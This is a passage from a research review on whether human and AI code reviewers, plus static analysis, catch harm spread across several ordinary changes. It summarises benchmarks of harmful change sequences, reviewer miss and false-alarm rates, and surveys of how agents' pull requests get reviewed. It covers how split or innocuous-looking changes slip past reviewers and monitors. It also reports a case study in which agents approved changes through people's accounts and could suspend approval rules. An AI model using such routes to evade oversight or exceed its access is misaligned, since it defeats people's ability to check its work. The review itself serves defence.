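The most relevant result for harmful sequences may come from Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), who studied working memory, the ability to keep information in mind during a task. According to Fregnan and colleagues, the experiment found that working memory was associated with finding defects spread over several places in the code, but only weakly with finding other kinds. This makes sense because a reviewer has to remember one part of a spread-out defect while reading the next. When the parts arrive in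 separate changes, perhaps weeks apart, the reviewer can't keep them all in working memory and has to rely on long-term memory or written notes.

### Applying the results to harmful sequences

None of these experiments tested a harmful sequence. Participants reviewed one piece of work in one sitting, and the flaws were the kinds that developers introduce by accident. In the three experiments by Braz, Fregnan and their colleagues, each flaw was also visible in the code on the screen. Fregnan and colleagues kept the two files with bugs unconnected so that they could measure the effect of position alone. This also removed the interactions that matter most in a harmful sequence.

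These detection rates also can't be combined to estimate how often reviewers would catch a harmful sequence, because the changes in it need not contain any flaw that is visible in isolation. If five changes did each contain such a flaw, and independent reviews found each one 46% of the time, the chance that all five would get through would be 0.54⁵, or about 5%, so reviewers would almost certainly notice at least one.

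Another limitation is that participants didn't know the code, which the researchers wrote from scratch so that nobody would have an advantage. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) objects that review experiments often use small changes from unknown systems and lack a real purpose or any contact between author and reviewer. Someone who has worked on a project for years might recognise that a change makes little sense in that project, or remember a related one from last month. They might also trust a familiar colleague and read less carefully. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

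The volunteers may not be typical reviewers either. In the 2022 security experiment, 357 of the 522 people who opened the study left before the end. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in code review than the average developer. But they had no responsibility for the program and would not have to fix it if it failed.

A dishonest author would probably make review harder than it was in these experiments, where participants had no reason to suspect dishonesty. The experiments suggest indirectly that suspicion would help, since people found far more security flaws when told to look for them. But looking for a weakness in the code is different from asking what a change is for, which no participant had to do. Deliberate harm spread over time is probably harder to detect than the flaws that researchers inserted, though this is an inference from how the tasks differ.

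More recent evidence gives little reason to think that AI assistance has made developers more alert to security problems. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked on code with an AI assistant. Only two developers identified security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the assistant's code would let any user edit another user's profile, and the other asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. The study was small and had no comparison group, and the developers were checking code they had requested themselves. A reviewer who receives the same code from a colleague would know even less about how it was written.

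## Tests of AI reviewers and static analysis on harm spread over several changes

The experiments with human reviewers did not include harmful sequences, but researchers have tested AI reviewers on them. An AI reviewer is a language model asked to approve or reject a change. It can reread a diff without remembering the first reading, so researchers can compare how it reviews identical code under different conditions.

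### Reviewing a whole sequence at once

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) contains 199 harmful sequences, each made up of three routine software tasks that together leave a security hole in a program. Steinberg and Gal confirmed each sequence by running an automated attack on the program, which fails after the first one or two tasks and succeeds after the third. Whether a sequence counts as harmful therefore doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. They also repeated 100 successful attacks by hand, and all 100 worked. When nine coding agents carried out the tasks, every agent produced exploitable software for more than half of the sequences.

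In the review test, ten AI reviewers read the cumulative diff of each sequence, which shows the combined effect of its changes. When asked for an ordinary review, they approved 24.8% of the sequences on average. (An appendix gives this average as 25.8%, but the ten rates it lists average 24.7%.) The best reviewer approved 9.5% and the worst 38.2%. When the reviewers could also search the whole code base, the average approval rate fell to 16.4%.

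A reviewer can therefore fail to recognise the mechanism even when shown all of it. Here, the researchers had already picked out the three relevant changes and joined them.

Steinberg and Gal measured these rates on a selected set of sequences, about half of roughly 400 candidates, and they warn against treating them as rates for ordinary engineering work. The programs were mostly web applications, so reviewers might do better or worse on operating systems or phone apps. No people reviewed the diffs. Five raters judged whether the task descriptions in 21 of the sequences looked suspicious, but they did not see the code.

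The reviewers did not all miss the same sequences. Steinberg and Gal report that a reviewer built on an OpenAI model and one built on an Anthropic model would together have caught all 199 sequences if a rejection from either was enough. Elsewhere they describe a sequence that two models from each company approved, so that result can't hold in every condition they tested. Using reviewers with different weaknesses is still reasonable, although each adds its own false alarms.

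### Security instructions and more context

Steinberg and Gal also told five reviewers to act as security testers, who had to look for a way to attack the changed software and could reject the change only if they named the type of weakness. Four of the five were among the original ten, and the fifth was Gemma-4-E4B, a small model that anyone can download and run. The table shows the share of harmful sequences that each reviewer approved.

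| Reviewer | Ordinary review of the diff | Ordinary review with the whole code base | Security instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 24.6% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59.8% | 70.9% | 11.6% |

The security instructions reduced the miss rate for all five models, as they had for human reviewers. They also helped more than access to the code base did for every model except GPT-5.4, so a project can't assume that the same instructions will work equally well on every model. Gemma missed more sequences when it had the whole code base, and Steinberg and Gal suggest that the extra text diluted its attention to the diff. They don't report testing security instructions together with the whole code base.

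Part of the improvement may come from how Steinberg and Gal chose the sequences. They write that they curated the set against reviewers with ordinary instructions, although they state in an appendix that reviewers' results did not feed back into the curation. If a sequence was more likely to enter the set because ordinary reviewers had approved it, almost any different kind of review would look better.

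The sequences also stayed the same when the instructions changed. Dishonest authors who knew about the security instructions could try to design work that gets past them, and Steinberg and Gal say they did not test this. The lowest miss rate, 3.0%, therefore applies to dishonest authors who had not prepared for that kind of review.

A low miss rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that rejected everything would miss nothing. Steinberg and Gal measured false alarms only for Gemma with security instructions, so we don't know how many harmless changes the other four would have rejected, or how many more Gemma rejected because of the instructions.

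*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 435 flawed functions and a harmless counterpart for each. One comparison used two prompts, one asking the models to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines and the other asking them to identify violations. With the second prompt, the models flagged on average 19.6 percentage points more of the flawed functions, but also 18.3 points more of the harmless ones. The change in wording made them flag more code but hardly improved their ability to tell flawed functions from harmless ones.

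The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. The models in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues judged isolated functions and gave very short explanations. The reviewers in *MOSAIC-Bench* had to work out an attack before rejecting anything. That is more demanding than looking for violations, and may have led them to drop suspicions they couldn't support. But without false-alarm rates for the same reviewers under both sets of instructions, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from a greater willingness to reject.

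### The effect of dividing the work

The reviewers in *MOSAIC-Bench* always saw the three changes together, so the results can't show whether dividing harmful work makes it harder to detect. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) tested this directly in *PRWeaver*. They built 208 harmful sequences, nearly all with two or three parts, in ten existing software projects and confirmed the harm by running the software. To check that every part was necessary, they left out each one in turn and confirmed that the harm disappeared while the program still worked.

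Six AI review systems (three review tools, each run with two models) judged the same harmful code as a single change and as a series of separate changes. They detected between 42% and 79% of cases in the single-change form and between 47% and 79% in the divided form. Every system did at least as well on the divided form, and no system's detection rate differed by more than five percentage points between the two.

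The scoring partly explains this result, which is surprising if we expect each part of a harmful sequence to look innocent. Wang and colleagues counted a sequence as detected if the reviewer identified the harm in any of its changes, so a sequence with three parts gave the reviewer three chances. Each review also used the current code base, which already contained the earlier parts, so a reviewer given the last part could search for the others. This made detection easier than if the reviewer had seen only the diff.

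The result suggests that splitting the harmful code across changes was not the main reason these systems failed. The best of them missed 21% of cases even when all the harmful code was in one change. In one case, a reviewer correctly described both important edits but mistook them for deliberate compromises between security and convenience, so it reported no problem.

In a test that also included ordinary changes by other people, the three tools detected 4 to 11 percentage points more sequences when they could search the project's history. The choice of tool mattered about as much. When all three used the same model, detection of divided sequences ranged from 60% to 71%, presumably because the tools differ in what they retrieve and how they direct the model.

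Wang and colleagues ran each review once and used another AI model to judge whether it identified the harm, so a difference of a few points between systems may mean little. The comparison between divided and undivided work is more reliable because it used the same 208 cases throughout and six systems gave similar results.

### Rejections for the wrong reason

Steinberg and Gal counted any rejection of a harmful sequence as a success, so a reviewer could reject a change because of a minor bug, miss the security hole, and still receive credit. Wang and colleagues required the reviewer to identify the harm, which may be one reason their detection rates are lower.

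In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, could identify why a change was harmful as well as reject it. They gave it 31 changes, each with a known security flaw. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of them but identified the known flaw in only 16. In 14 of the changes, the flaw was a missing check. CodeRabbit blocked nine of these and identified the flaw in three. When a rejection misses the known flaw, the developer may fix whatever the reviewer complained about and resubmit the change with the flaw still in it.

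Missing checks are hard to detect because there is no faulty line to find. The reviewer has to show that the program needs a check and doesn't have one, often by comparing the change with similar code elsewhere. CodeRabbit identified 16 of the 24 flaws whose evidence was all in files that the change touched, but none of the seven that required evidence from other files. Seven is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The parts of a harmful sequence can also be in different files, so a reviewer of the last change would often need to look beyond it.

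Chen and colleagues built their own reviewer, PRGuard, to reduce the gap. Before looking for flaws, it describes what a change does and then collects related code from the rest of the project. It then proposes possible flaws, and a separate step tests each one against the code. One version of PRGuard blocked 22 of the 31 changes and identified the known flaw in 22. It had an advantage because another version had originally discovered 12 of the flaws. The design is still sensible because it makes the reviewer look for evidence against its first guess.

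Newer models have the same difficulty with diagnosis, though they are better at finding flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes to large projects such as the Firefox browser. Nearly all of the changes had introduced a security flaw by accident, and a few were repairs that had failed to remove one. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Four models, including GPT-6 sol and Claude Opus 5.5, found about three quarters each. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave a different explanation of what was wrong.

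These were single changes and honest mistakes, so the results don't measure detection of harmful sequences. However, Yang and colleagues found that the models detected about 70% of flaws whose cause was in one file, but under 40% of those involving five or more, even when the diffs were similar in size. The model had access to all the files at once, so the difficulty was in working out how they affected one another, which a reviewer of a harmful sequence also has to do.

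One limitation of *MOSAIC-Bench* is that its reviewers were models from early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced. In the comparison of models, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that the older GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. The best reviewers available now would probably approve fewer of Steinberg and Gal's sequences than the ones they tested. But all eight models in the study by Yang and colleagues missed the same 23 flaws, about 9% of the total, so better models haven't removed the problem.

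Yang and colleagues also tested two security-focused review systems, comparing each with an ordinary coding tool running the same model. OpenAI's system had a detection rate 8.3 percentage points lower than the ordinary tool's, mostly because it more often reported nothing, and it cost about five times as much. Anthropic's had a detection rate 7.7 points higher, at about ten times the cost. Telling a reviewer to concentrate on security can therefore make it less likely to report flaws as well as better at spotting them, and a project would have to test a particular set-up to know which effect is larger.

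### What static analysis found

Steinberg and Gal ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool that compares code with written rules, on the software after all three tasks were complete. It flagged 87 of the 199 sequences (44%). This count is generous because it includes any sequence that triggered a security warning, even if the warning was unrelated to the actual vulnerability.

Semgrep flagged about two thirds of the data-flow flaws, in which untrusted data reaches an operation where it can do damage. It flagged only about a third of the logic flaws, in which the program permits something its owners wouldn't want. These rates are approximate because the groups in the published table add up to 89 of 197 sequences instead of 87 of 199.

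A rule can trace untrusted data much as CodeQL does, according to Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview*. Rules suit data-flow flaws because the danger is much the same in every program. In SQL injection, for example, untrusted text runs as a database command, which should never happen whatever the program is for. Someone who knows the database software can therefore write the rule once, and thousands of projects can use it without adding any project-specific information.

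Whether code has a logic flaw depends on what the program is supposed to do. If a ticket company's website shows one customer another customer's order, every operation may be normal, because the page is meant to read orders from the database and display them. The mistake is that the program doesn't check whose order it is. *SPLASH* (2026) explains that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Developers could write a rule for their own project that requires an ownership check wherever the program reads an order, but they would first have to decide who may see which orders.

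Semgrep warns that its free Community Edition will miss many security flaws because it analyses code only within a single function or file. Steinberg and Gal used the public rules, so the paid product might catch more of the flaws where data passes through several files. Someone would still have to specify who is allowed to see an order.

CodeQL did no better in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. Its standard security queries applied to 21 of the 31 cases and identified none of the known flaws, though they produced one warning about something else. The known flaws were mostly in how a project enforced its own rules, and we would expect a general tool to struggle with those.

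*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared the static analyzers Semgrep and CodeQL with human judgements of code written by an AI model. Semgrep agreed with the human label on 65% of samples and CodeQL on 61%. The humans had judged 61% of the samples secure, so a tool that called every sample secure would have matched CodeQL's agreement rate. Semgrep found about half of the flawed samples, and CodeQL only about a third.

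Static analysis is still worth running because it is fast and gives the same answer every time. OWASP notes that it can be run repeatedly on large amounts of software, and lists database injection among the flaws it identifies well. But a clean result is weak evidence that a sequence of changes is harmless, particularly when the harm would depend on who is allowed to do what.

### Rare harm and false alarms

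Gemma looks good enough to use when given security instructions. It detected 88.4% of the harmful sequences, and each review cost about a tenth of a cent. To measure false alarms, Steinberg and Gal gave Gemma 608 changes that eight open-source projects had accepted in 2025. It rejected 28 of them, or 4.6%.

How useful such a reviewer would be depends on how common harmful changes are. Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful. Let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, *h* the number of harmful changes and *n* the number of harmless ones. The share of alarms that are right is then:

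*dh* / (*dh* + *fn*) = (0.884 × 10) / (0.884 × 10 + 0.046 × 9,990) ≈ 0.019

The reviewer would raise about 9 true alarms and 460 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right. Someone who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 78 hours, and after the first hundred or so false ones would probably start dismissing the rest too quickly.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more of the harmful changes. If a reviewer caught all ten harmful changes but had Gemma's false-alarm rate, still only about 2% of its alarms would be right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly a fiftieth of Gemma's.

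The reviewer could still help decide where people should look. It would reduce 10,000 changes to about 470 and keep nine of the ten harmful ones, so a flagged change would be about 19 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. An organisation with enough security staff might accept that workload. Blocking every flagged change automatically or treating an alarm as evidence against the author would be a mistake.

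All of this assumes that benchmark rates carry over to practice, which is doubtful for several reasons. The figure of 10 harmful changes in 10,000 is invented, since nobody knows the true number. Gemma's false-alarm rate also varied between projects, from zero to 12%. Steinberg and Gal treated accepted changes as harmless if they had caused no known trouble afterwards, but the flawed changes studied by Yang and colleagues had also been in accepted code before anyone reported the flaws, so some of Gemma's 28 "false" alarms could have been correct.

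Gemma's detection rate was also measured on cumulative diffs of three related changes, while its false-alarm rate was measured on single changes. Steinberg and Gal did not test it on harmless sets of three. In practice, nobody would pick out the right three changes for Gemma to review. If it read every possible pair among 1,000 changes and its false-alarm rate stayed at 4.6%, it would raise about 23,000 false alarms.

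A company can greatly reduce false alarms when it reviews single changes. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes a system at Datadog, a monitoring software company, where an AI model checks nearly 10,000 pull requests a week for malicious code. The first versions raised false alarms on more than 10% of harmless changes, which would be about 1,000 a week. Six months later, the reported rate was 0.03%, or about three a week.

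Most of the improvement came from better instructions and examples. The team listed known false alarms in the model's instructions, excluded patterns they considered safe, and added hundreds of labelled changes to their test set. Security staff then checked every alert for several months and used the results to adjust the system. Lamb and colleagues found that switching to a newer model usually made less difference than improving the instructions and data.

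They also report a balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful changes that the system flagged and the share of harmless changes that it passed. Since the second share can't exceed 100%, the system must have caught at least 87% of the harmful changes in the test set. With 10 harmful changes in 10,000, those rates would give about 9 true alarms and 3 false ones, so about three quarters of the alarms would be right.

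The company reports these figures for a product it sells, and it is unclear which data produced the 0.03% false alarm rate. Lamb and colleagues list it among results on a test set of hundreds of changes, where even one false alarm would normally give a higher rate. It may come from the months of live use instead.

The system also reviews each change separately. Its examples of success contained openly malicious code, such as code that steals passwords, which is easier to recognise than harm that depends on several ordinary edits. Some of the methods that reduced false alarms could make harmful sequences harder to detect. The team taught the system not to flag changes that look risky but are usually safe, and a change in a harmful sequence may look exactly like one of those.

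## Project records and surveys of how agents' code is reviewed

Project records show how people review code at work, where they have deadlines and know their colleagues. The records rarely show what share of flaws reviewers miss, because a flaw that nobody has noticed isn't recorded. The researchers who studied these records were looking for ordinary flaws, not series of changes that together cause harm. The records can still show which changes get attention and what reviewers do when they have doubts, and both affect whether anyone can connect one change with another.

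### Caught and missed flaws in Chromium OS

Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, requires review of every change, but security flaws still get through. To find out why, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, ran a case-control study comparing 516 reviews in which someone pointed out a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contributed to one.

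The researchers found the successful reviews, those that caught a flaw, by searching comments for words such as "overflow" and "password" and reading the results. To find the unsuccessful ones, they started with 239 flaws that the project had later fixed and traced the faulty lines back to the changes that introduced them. The sizes of the two groups depend on these search methods, so dividing the 374 unsuccessful reviews by the total would not give a miss rate.

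The 239 flaws were traced to 374 changes, so some flaws must have come from more than one change. Honest developers can evidently introduce a flaw in stages too, although the tracing relied partly on rules of thumb about which lines had contributed. The study counted each change as a separate missed review, so it doesn't show whether flaws introduced in stages were harder to catch.

Reviewers did better with flaws they could recognise from a few lines of code. They caught 65 of the 82 calculation errors in the sample but only 8 of the 66 access control flaws, which usually require understanding more of the program. The search methods may exaggerate this difference, because a keyword search easily finds comments about flaws with familiar names. But the pattern fits with tests in which AI reviewers also had trouble when the evidence was in several files.

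Paul and colleagues then built a statistical model to estimate how features of a review affected the odds of catching a flaw. Nine features made a clear difference. The number of directories (folders) in a change had the most explanatory power, and reviewers were less likely to catch a flaw when a change touched more of them. Changes in more directories also tended to have more files and more lines. Of these three overlapping measures, the researchers kept only directories in the model, so the result may reflect the size of a change as much as how spread out it was.

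Reviewers who had taken part in a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a flaw in it, but those who had done more reviews overall were less likely to. Paul and colleagues suggest that the busiest reviewers may be tired or have less time for each change. Those reviewers might also receive the hardest changes, which the statistical model could only partly control for.

Reviewers were also more successful when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. A person reviewing an agent's changes may get to know the agent's habits, but will learn little that way about the habits of whoever gave it the task.

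Adding reviewers made no clear difference. A second reviewer may still help, since projects may assign more reviewers to changes that are harder to judge, which could hide any benefit. But a project shouldn't assume that two approvals make a change much safer than one.

### What happens after a reviewer raises a concern

In *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied four projects from the OpenStack community, which makes software for running cloud services, and the Qt community, which makes tools for building applications. They collected 432,585 review comments and read the 20,995 that contained a security-related keyword. Only 614 of these identified a security flaw, about 0.14% of all the comments collected. The true share may be higher, because the keyword search would have missed any comment that described a flaw in other words.

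Reviewers raised 539 of the 614 concerns, and developers raised the rest. Developers resolved 355 of the reviewers' concerns (66%) and left 161 (30%) unresolved. The outcome of the other 23 was unclear. "Resolved" includes cases where the developer abandoned the whole change. Developers fixed 81% of flaws when the reviewer proposed a specific solution, compared with 60% when the reviewer only pointed out the problem.

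Ninety-seven of the unresolved flaws had a stated reason for not being fixed. The most common was that the flaw was not worth fixing at the time (44 cases), followed by disagreement between the developer and the reviewer (33). In six cases, people decided the problem was outside the scope of the change. One developer wrote that a problem "should be investigated in another patch".

Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, found more unresolved problems in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and PHP, a programming language for websites. They looked for coding weaknesses, which are mistakes that could lead to a security problem even if nobody has shown how to exploit them. In 400 review comments sampled from each project, reviewers raised weaknesses at least 21 times as often as explicit vulnerabilities. Counting only vulnerabilities,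 as earlier studies had done, therefore underestimates how often reviewers raise security issues.

Developers tried to fix between 39% and 41% of the weaknesses that reviewers raised, depending on the project. They acknowledged another 30% to 36% without immediately changing the code, sometimes because they had agreed to make the fix in a separate change. In 6% to 9% of cases, the project merged the change before the discussion was resolved.

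Putting off a fix is often sensible, because a change that tries to repair everything nearby is harder to review. But unless someone opens a separate report, the concern stays in the discussion of a finished change, where the next reviewer has little reason to look. A reviewer might correctly suspect that a change would become dangerous when combined with a later one, and the suspicion could be forgotten by the time the later change arrived.

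### How often people review agents' changes

Much of what researchers know about the review of agents' work comes from AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests, labelled by whether an agent or a person wrote them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the dataset's more popular projects, those with at least 100 GitHub stars. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects where the dataset had both.

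The table shows who took part in the recorded reviews, as a share of all changes in each group.

| Recorded review | All agents' changes (33,596) | Agents' changes in shared projects (9,616) | People's changes in the same projects (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| **Any person** | **15.9%** | **30.1%** | **30.8%** |

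The first column suggests that agents' work gets very little human review. In projects with changes from both agents and people, however, people took part in reviewing almost the same share of each, which suggests that reviewers weren't neglecting code because an AI wrote it. The low overall figure comes mainly from the other projects, where people took part in reviewing only about 10% of agents' changes. Some of those projects may have only one developer, with nobody else to review the work.

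Duma and colleagues did not adjust their comparison for the size or complexity of the changes, so agents' changes might have needed more review than people's, or less. The figures also include changes that the projects rejected, so they don't show that 61.4% of the agents' code entered these projects without review.

Silent approvals are a bigger problem for interpreting the figures. A maintainer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without commenting. Duma and colleagues couldn't distinguish these changes from ones nobody had read, so they counted every change without comments as unreviewed. The share of agents' changes that nobody read is therefore probably below 61.4%, but we don't know how far below.

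The figures for human review may also be too high, because a person who writes only "lgtm" (looks good to me) counts as a reviewer. Duma and colleagues tried to separate such remarks from real evaluation, but the people sorting the comments disagreed too often. In the shared projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix something or run the tests, compared with under 2% on people's changes. These instructions don't show whether the person studied the code or only noticed that a test had failed.

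An average across agents also hides large differences. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and found review records for 5.4% of the changes by Codex, OpenAI's agent, but 51.2% of those by GitHub's Copilot. Changes by Anthropic's Claude Code waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours. The paper connects Copilot's higher number of reviews with its close integration into GitHub, so the differences may reflect how people use each product more than how much they trust it.

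### Changes that mention security

Reviewers might save their attention for changes that affect security. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, looked for such changes among the same 33,596. They searched titles and descriptions for security-related words, checked the matches by hand, and confirmed 1,293 as security-related, about 4%. Most of these added protection or supporting material, such as tests, documentation and better error handling, rather than repairing a known vulnerability.

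Projects merged these changes less often than agents' other changes and took longer to review them. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny, which is plausible, but a long wait may include days when nobody is reading the change, and a project can reject a change for reasons unrelated to security. Rejection was also more strongly associated with complexity and wordiness than with explicit security topics, so reviewers may partly have been reacting to changes that were tiresome to read.

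The sample can't show how reviewers treat changes that affect security but have no security keyword in their title or description, because the search would miss them. For example, a change described as tidying up a settings page might also alter who can see customers' addresses. Most changes in a harmful sequence would probably be missing from the sample, because they look like routine work.

Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, avoided this problem by examining the contents of changes instead of their descriptions. They used an AI model and manual checks to find insecure practices in 4,022 agent-written changes from AIDev. These included real passwords and keys left in the code. Existing human and automated review had missed 81.1% of these passwords and keys before the code entered the project.

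This is one of the few miss rates available from real projects. Researchers can calculate it because a leaked password remains recognisable in the code even if nobody exploits it. The rate is surprisingly high for a simple flaw that is usually visible in a single line. Some of these changes may never have had a reviewer, though, so the rate may include passwords in changes nobody read as well as those that reviewers overlooked.

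Sakib and colleagues found that people working alongside the agents had introduced 67.6% of these leaks. *Not All Agents Are Equal* similarly found passwords or keys in 2.2% of people's changes, compared with 0.9% of agents' changes. A project that reserved careful review for agents' changes could therefore miss many of the leaks.

### What reviewers say they do

Surveys can cover habits that leave no record, such as running the code locally, but they depend on people describing their own behavior accurately. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners matching questions about changes written by people and changes mostly generated by AI. The answers suggest that practitioners are much more cautious about the AI-generated changes.

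| Reported by respondents | Person's change | AI's change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

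The shift away from relying on tests makes sense because an agent often writes both the tests and the code. Reasoning through the critical cases takes more effort, but the reviewer may notice something nobody thought to test.

A second paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), appears to report further answers from the same survey, since the number of respondents and their backgrounds are identical. Respondents said whether they would accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automatic tests. They were less willing to do this for AI-generated changes than for people's changes in all eight categories of work. For security-sensitive code, only 5.4% were likely to accept an AI's change on those terms, compared with 8.4% for a person's. This is somewhat reassuring, but reviewers can be stricter about security-sensitive code only if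 they recognise that a change affects security.

Rahman and colleagues state that their survey measures reported judgements, not behaviour. They collected 3,873 email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses, so the respondents may care more about review than most developers do. Respondents answered each question about changes made by people before the matching question about changes made by AI, which may have encouraged them to emphasise the difference.

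Evidence about how reviewers actually behave is mixed. An experiment found that labelling code as AI-written had no clear effect on reviewers' decisions, and human participation in the shared AIDev projects was about the same for agents' changes as for people's. But Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Reviewers probably do treat some AI changes more carefully, but the difference seems smaller than reviewers themselves report.

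Reviewers' extra caution with AI-generated code may not extend to checking earlier changes. Many respondents said they examined related files or the project's history when checking difficult logic, but the share was not significantly higher for AI-generated code. Of the 158 people who explained why approving AI's changes was harder, about 40% worried that the AI hadn't known enough about the rest of the system, which leaves the reviewer to supply that knowledge.

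*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a separate survey of about 200 developers, suggests that everyday checks are less demanding. When reviewing agents' code, 63% compared the result with the requirements and 56% inspected the diff. Only 21% relied on another developer and 12% on another AI tool. These figures describe what developers generally check, so some of the other 44% may still inspect a diff occasionally.

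In the same survey, 63% of developers said they required a warning or their own approval before an agent took a risky action, but only 20% logged or audited what agents did. A log would let someone see later how several actions fitted together, even if each had seemed harmless at the time, whereas an approval prompt lets a person stop one action at a time.

Few projects appear to have turned these habits into rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement, which may mean only that a person takes responsibility for each change.

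### More code than people can read

Reviewers may have too much code to read, even if they want to read all of it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8% of respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written changes became common in their projects. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. Both figures are based on developers' impressions rather than counts, so they show only that many developers feel they are falling behind.

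*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that agents wrote more than 99% of the saved code in 41% of sessions. Agents rarely signalled uncertainty, and users typically found errors only by inspecting the output.

The rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is an extreme example. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate the program into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner. The old version had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,340 hours, or more than 33 working weeks, to read it.

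The new version was longer. The change added over a million lines, which would take at least another 2,500 hours to read at the same speed of 400 lines an hour. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so keeping up would have required about 195 people reading at once.

At least two AI reviewers checked each piece of work, and an existing test suite with a million checks compared the program's behaviour with what its developers expected. Sumner monitored the process, read some of the output, and changed the instructions when something went wrong, but did not try to have people read all of it. This was reasonable for a translation, because the old program already defined what the new one should do, but most new features have no such standard.

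Sumner describes an AI reviewer that received only the diff and an instruction to assume the code was wrong. It was deliberately not shown the author's reasoning, since a reviewer who reads a persuasive explanation may accept it too easily. This is a sensible way to find bugs, and Sumner gives examples of serious ones it caught. But a reviewer that sees only the diff can't compare the change with the original request or find out why someone wanted it.

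The Bun case was also a single, very large change with an openly stated purpose, so its size is not typical of ordinary work. A harmful sequence of changes could be much smaller and still go unnoticed among hundreds of others.

### When an AI's approval counts towards merging

Projects can respond to the volume of changes by letting an AI reviewer approve them. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that Copilot's approval can count towards the number of approvals a project requires. The feature is in public preview. It is off until an administrator enables it, and the administrator can limit it to particular files.

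Every Copilot review now also assesses whether the change is ready to approve. GitHub states that this assessment alone does not count towards merging. If someone adds to the change after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would, and Copilot has to review the new version.

A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could automatically review very large changes and changes written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. The announcement about approvals lists no exception for that agent's changes. A project that enables both features and requires only one approval should therefore check whether a person must still approve the agent's work.

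A required approval from Copilot is better than no review, and it may let people concentrate on riskier changes. But in tests, AI reviewers have approved a substantial share of harmful sequences of changes, even when they saw all the changes together. Limiting Copilot to certain files can protect obviously sensitive code, such as a login system, but it offers less protection when the harm comes from how several ordinary files work together.

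An agent may also have given an approval that comes from a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (2026) is a case study of a financial technology startup where agents worked through people's accounts. It identifies 71 approvals where the records don't show whether a person or an agent made the decision. The author, who worked at the company, stresses that a person may have made some or all of them.

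The same credentials that let an agent approve a change also let it suspend the rule requiring approval. According to the case study, shared credentials were a weakness before agents existed, but agents used that weakness far more often. From the outside, the records looked the same as those of a company where two people had checked each change.

This also affects research that relies on account names to identify human reviewers. Duma and colleagues removed accounts that appeared to belong to bots, but an agent using an ordinary developer's account could still be counted as a person. Some of the human participation they recorded may therefore have come from agents, although we can't estimate how much from one startup's experience.

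## Reported cases of hidden harmful work

Project records rarely show whether anyone meant to cause harm, so most evidence of deliberate harm comes from individual cases that someone discovered and reported. In three of the best-documented cases, someone submitted flawed or malicious code to software that other people rely on. In two others, attackers used coding agents for their own purposes, and nobody independent reviewed the work.

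### XZ Utils

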